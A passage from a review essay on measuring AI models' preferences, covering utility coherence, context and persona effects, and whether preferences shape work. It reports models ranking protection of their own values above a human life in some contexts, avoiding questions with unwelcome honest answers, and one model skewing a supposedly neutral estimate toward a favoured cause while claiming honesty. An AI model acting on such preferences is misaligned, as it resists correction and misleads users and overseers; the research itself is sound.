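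Badly made ladders are unlikely to explain these failures, because models choosing between two rungs of the same ladder picked the better one about 97% of the time on average. A model can thus prefer rung 5 to rung 4 and still choose rung 4 more often than rung 5 when each is paired with the same third statement.

The pass rates make the problem look larger than it is, because a curve has six steps and one small dip fails it. If dips were independent and equally likely at each step, a 74% pass rate would mean a dip at about 5% of steps, and a 25% pass rate would mean a dip at about 20%. Ajayi and colleagues also find that a statement's rung helps predict whether it wins. They fitted a simple formula that estimates a ladder statement's chance of winning from its rung and the statement it faced. They then compared pairs of new trials, one that the ladder statement won and one that it lost.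 The formula gave the winning trial the higher probability 92% of the time, compared with 66% after they shuffled the rungs.

A high pass rate can also be misleading, because a completely flat curve passes. Opus 4.6's average curves were notably flat. With reasoning, it had the highest pass rate of the 16 configurations tested but the smallest share of curves with a statistically reliable trend (58%, compared with 86% for GPT-5.4 nano without reasoning). Flat curves are compatible with a utility function, since a model might value every version of one outcome above another, but they are a weak test of whether the model has one.

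Coherence also varied by subject. With reasoning on, 89% of curves for ladders about life and species passed, compared with 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but the comparison is tentative because it rests on only four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom. We also don't know whether models newer than GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 would do better.

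### Changing the writing task

*Utility Engineering* tested robustness by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typos, changing the labels and inserting the questions into unrelated software work. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed highly correlated across these changes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) made a more substantial change by asking for the same choices as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared the results with those from a neutral prompt. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between all pairs of 50 outcomes and could reason in the style of the task before answering.

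The ranking of outcomes was broadly similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between any two. But on average 61% of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least one pair of contexts. The changes were largest for animals, human lives and the model's own continuation, and smallest for world events such as nuclear war. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. This was true for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

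A separate experiment on preferences between countries suggests that the shifts in preference between contexts are more than noise. For Llama 3.3 (70B), changing the context had a significant effect in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording the prompt and 5% for changing the temperature.

#### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known results of *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates between goods. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form $a\ln N + b$ to the utility of $N$ units of each good, then found the quantities at which two goods had equal utility. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

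These exchange rates change much more easily than rankings. If $a = 1$ for both goods, a gap of 2.3 between their values of $b$ gives a rate of ten to one, and raising or lowering that gap by 0.7 doubles or halves the rate. A change in context could therefore greatly alter an exchange rate while leaving nearly every ranking intact.

Trhlik and colleagues measured the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, with the utility of "no change" set to zero, rather than a number of lives. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. The ratio becomes unstable when either utility is close to zero, but this variation is still good evidence against quoting one exchange rate as a fixed property of a model.

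#### Whose utilities they are

A different writing task may also change which character the model answers as. Mazeika and colleagues prompted a model to answer as various politicians. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump 0.13. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fits separate utilities to seven personas of one model, including its default Assistant, and finds no correlation above 0.51 between any two.

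The network can thus produce answers that fit many utility functions, and the prompt determines which one they fit. The high correlations between writing tasks suggest that roughly the Assistant's ranking persists across ordinary work, with some changes between tasks. That ranking helps predict easy choices in a new context, but to predict a close call between a human life and the model's own continuation, we would need to test the model in that context.

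### Could an image generator take the test?

Stable Diffusion outputs only pictures, so it can't answer "A" or "B". The nearest equivalent to asking it to choose is to name both options in a prompt, such as "a cat or a dog", and count what appears in 1,000 images. An experimenter could fit utilities to the results for some pairs of animals and use them to predict the results for other pairs, reverse the order of the words, or add a third animal. Some pictures would show both animals or a blend of the two, so the experimenter would have to decide beforehand how to count them.

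These would be tests because each prompt has its own distribution of images, and the distributions don't have to agree. Counting animals under a single prompt wouldn't test anything. If "an animal" gives 50% dogs, 30% cats and 20% horses, the logarithms of those shares are utilities that fit perfectly, but the same calculation would also fit the rolls of a loaded die.

Even if an image generator passed, we couldn't tell whether it was choosing an action or an outcome, because a picture of a cat is both. We can tell with a language model because the letter A stands for an outcome, and the experimenter can change which one. When the model switches letters to stay with the $10,000, its choice follows the outcome rather than the letter. Some newer systems produce both images and text and could take the original test, but their written answers wouldn't show what governs their pictures.

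Buchanan and Foster measure what they call a default preference, the one a model shows when its instructions leave a trade-off open. A prompt for "an animal" also leaves the species open. If an image generator nearly always responds with a deer, this is a choice in the sense that it could have drawn another animal.

A language model's default choice between portfolios depends on their terms. If the return on the riskier one rises far enough, the model switches to it, at a point the fitted utility predicts. But when an image generator usually draws a deer for "an animal", that default may depend only on how people write captions. Someone who photographs a dog usually writes "dog", so pictures labelled "an animal" may contain more deer than dogs. The same generator could then draw mostly dogs for "a dog or a deer", and no ranking of the two animals would predict both results. Calling the default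 a preference would be useful if rankings from vague prompts predicted the results for named options, across many animals and wordings. Otherwise, we can just say that "an animal" usually produces a deer.

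## Do measured preferences guide other behaviour?

The utilities that researchers fit to language models' choices predict further answers to the same sort of question, but they might not predict other behaviour. A judge at a dog show can similarly rank a hundred dogs consistently without wanting to own any of them. People's preferences usually also motivate them. For example, someone who wants a particular charity to get a grant will usually put more work into the application. To predict what a model does when nobody is asking it to choose between A and B, we need to know whether its preferences motivate it too.

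### Promising a preferred outcome

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether measured preferences guide other behaviour by turning preferred outcomes into rewards. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Each outcome was either a political policy or a number of lives saved, for example of people from a certain country or religion, or of animals of a certain species. The utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fit.

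The models then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three language models, which saw the texts but not the promised outcomes, picked the better one. Other comparisons used the same tasks and judges but varied something else in the prompt:

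| First text written with | Second text written with | First text wins |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high | An outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| A request for maximum effort | No such request | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |
| An outcome the model ranks high | The ordinary prompt from the effort test | 48.6% |

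The first result is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect, whereas the request for effort worked in 25 of them. The request for effort also made the failure reports 66 words longer on average, compared with less than two words for a preferred outcome.

The other comparisons rule out several simple explanations. The effort test shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. The last row shows that the models weren't already doing their best for outcomes they liked, because those texts were no better than the ones the effort request easily beat. Larger gaps in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The promised result can still affect the writing, since models wrote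 worse texts when winning would fund something harmful, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals.

A model might still disbelieve the promise, since it would be strange for a sponsor to save 1,000 lives because of an essay. Ackerman replies that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their reasoning, which is useful evidence, and that harmful outcomes promised in the same kind of prompt did change the writing. The second point is weaker, because training could have taught a model to hold back whenever a prompt mentions bioweapons, whether or not it believes that anyone will build them. The effect of the harmful outcomes shows that the models noticed what was promised, but not that they believed it would happen.

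The experiment also can't rule out a very small effect, and it didn't include the most capable models, which were too expensive to test. It used writing tasks because a strong appeal for effort had not improved scores on standard science, maths and coding tests. On tasks where models do as well as they can by default, even a strong desire for the reward would not improve their performance.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

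In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they picked. The outcome of each choice was the model's own next task, so the test didn't rely on the model trusting a sponsor to deliver it.

One experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as 20 items or 40. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). At the same output length, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. This difference tended to be larger in models with greater general capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that didn't reason, though the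 second figure was not statistically significant with so few models.

In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, mostly real ones from the website Quora. They liked explaining concepts and disliked recommending products or making ethical judgements. All 20 avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The average effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which means that such a question would lose to an otherwise similar one about 86% of the time. (The models labelled the questions themselves and agreed only moderately on the labels.)

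Models ranked question types similarly, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. The correlations were lower, around 0.5 to 0.6, for professional tasks such as those from real estate or scientific services. More capable models had fewer circular preferences between questions. Among professional tasks, the same trend nearly disappeared when Wang and colleagues left out models that strongly favoured whichever option came first or second.

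Anthropic runs similar tests on its own models before release. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of its results for Claude Mythos Preview, the company compared 3,600 synthetic tasks in pairs. A task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted the choices. Mythos Preview's choices had the strongest link with difficulty, and it was the first model with a statistically significant preference for tasks that gave it more autonomy. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 doesn't avoid tasks that users present in a cold or contemptuous way.

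Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes choices between being helpful and getting something that improves the model's own situation, such as being told about its harmful mistakes. Mythos 5.1 chose its own welfare less often than most earlier models. In interviews, its most frequent concern was that its reports about itself might be unreliable, because training could have taught it to answer positively. Training could shape its choices between tasks in the same way, so measuring choices instead of reports doesn't remove this problem.

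Models' reports about tasks at least predict their choices. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five older models to rate their motivation for each task from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, the models tended to choose and carry out the task they had rated higher. The ratings also correlated at about 0.33 with the quality of the work. But this correlation is across different tasks, so it doesn't show that motivation improves the work. A model may give a low rating to a task such as counting to a billion, one of the tedious tasks in the study, because it expects to do it badly.

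Nahum and colleagues gave models the same task with different introductions. Telling a model that its effort was pointless made its work worse, while encouragement, such as promising it $1,000, had mixed effects. This fits the results of the writing competition, where models responded much more to being told how hard to try than to what they would gain.

### Does training explain these preferences?

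Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences they found are "emergent", meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. For example, developers want models to do tedious work, so the models' dislike of it seems to be unintended. The argument is stronger for some preferences than for others.

Models' avoidance of unwelcome truths is probably the easiest preference to explain by training. People who rate a model's answers may give higher ratings to what they like to hear, and Wang and colleagues suspect that training on such ratings causes the avoidance. This preference conflicts with the honesty that developers want, even though their training may have rewarded it.

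Another of their examples is a preference for "leisure". They let models write about anything, and 84% of the 400 resulting essays were contemplative. They then used a language model to write questions that would elicit similar essays. Nearly every model preferred these questions to every type of Quora question. But models also prefer well-written questions, so they may have been responding partly to the polished wording. Rewriting the Quora questions in the same style would help separate the two explanations. If the preference survived, it would be good evidence that what models write freely predicts which questions they choose.

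The dislike of tedium is harder to explain, because developers have good reason to reward tedious work. But all three tedious tasks had answers that could be wrong, unlike the creative ones. A model that gets each item right 99% of the time has a 45% chance of getting 80 items all correct, but only a 20% chance with 160. A model rewarded in training for perfect answers would therefore have a reason to choose the shorter list of temperatures, but no similar reason to write fewer metaphors. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because more capable models avoided tedious tasks more, even though they should make fewer mistakes. A better test would be a tedious task almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying one word many times.

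Even a preference that no developer rewarded could come from the training text. People often complain about boring work, and a network that learned to imitate them might choose as they would. Comparing the chat models with their base models could show whether the preference existed before reward training, but Wang and colleagues didn't have access to the base models. Their results make it likely that models have preferences nobody intended, but not that those preferences are independent of training.

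### Inferring costs from medical decisions

A preference can also show in how a model handles risk. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave models descriptions of patients and asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate prompt, they asked for the probability that the patient was ill. They then worked out which penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral would best explain the decisions.

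Suppose a false alarm has a penalty of 1, a missed illness 4 and a deferral 0.5. If the probability of illness is $p$, the expected penalty is $1-p$ for diagnosing it and $4p$ for ruling it out. The best policy is to rule out the illness when $p$ is below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50% and defer in between. Different penalties would move these thresholds, so a model's decisions contain information about the penalties it assigns.

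The inferred costs matched 61% to 82% of each model's decisions, while the costs that models stated when asked matched only 24% to 60%. The comparison favours the inferred costs because the researchers fitted them to those same decisions. In some settings the models deferred almost every time, so always predicting deferral would have worked about as well as using a cost function.

A harder test is to predict how models' decisions will change when their instructions change. Yamin and colleagues told the models to use particular costs and calculated how much their decisions should improve if they did. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56. The models usually moved in the right direction but often went too far or not far enough. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the calculation used the costs the models seemed to adopt after the instruction, but this is partly an after-the-fact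 explanation because it relies on the new decisions.

Telling the models the true probability of illness gave a worse result, with a correlation of −0.26 between predicted and actual improvements. In decision theory, new evidence changes an agent's beliefs but not its utilities. But when the prompt contained an explicit probability, the models also acted as if deferring had a lower utility. The inferred utilities therefore describe how a model decides under one kind of prompt and may not carry over to another.

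### From rankings to advice and estimates

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five leading models rank 72 entities that a user might donate to. They then tested whether each model's ranking predicted several kinds of behaviour in separate conversations.

Measured preferences predicted advice very well. When a user asked which of two entities to support, each model's recommendations had a rank correlation of at least 0.94 with its own preferences. But the prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. All five models also refused more often to give advice when they liked the options less.

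Preferences had a much weaker effect on the quality of the models' work. The experimenters asked reading-comprehension questions and told the models that correct answers would win money for one of the entities. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one was less accurate for them, and two showed no clear effect. In the model with the clearest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. No model showed a significant effect on longer tasks that required tools, but these tests were too small to detect a slight one.

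*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) found that values can also affect answers that are supposed to be neutral. In one test, a user wants an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet that will send money to a good or a bad cause depending on the answer. In one example, the good cause would benefit only if Claude Opus 4.6 estimated 40 million or less. A summary of its reasoning shows estimates of 54, 52.6, 48 and 41 million before it settled on 36 million. Along the way, it repeatedly insisted that it was giving an honest answer.

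In most of these tests, Betley and colleagues inferred the model's values from the bias itself, so the tests don't show that a separately measured preference predicts the bias. The exception is a test in which they asked models how much they liked various leisure activities and, in a separate conversation, asked them to pick one of two activities at random for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activity they had rated higher, even when they had access to a clock that they could have used to make a random choice.

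These results may all arise because a preference matters most when several answers would be acceptable. A model that recommends a charity, picks a task or estimates the number of spots on a giraffe has to choose an answer, and its preference can affect which one it chooses. A model writing an essay doesn't have to choose between saving one group of people and saving another. Training has also rewarded models for good work regardless of who benefits, and Slama and colleagues suggest that this may outweigh the effect of the models' preferences on performance.

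Some evidence doesn't fully fit this explanation. Models wrote worse texts for harmful causes, and in an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues, they put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Preferences may therefore affect effort in some situations, particularly when a model objects to the result. One test would make effort a choice by letting a model in the writing competition decide how many drafts to write before submitting one. If the model wanted the promised outcomes, it should write more drafts for those it ranks high.
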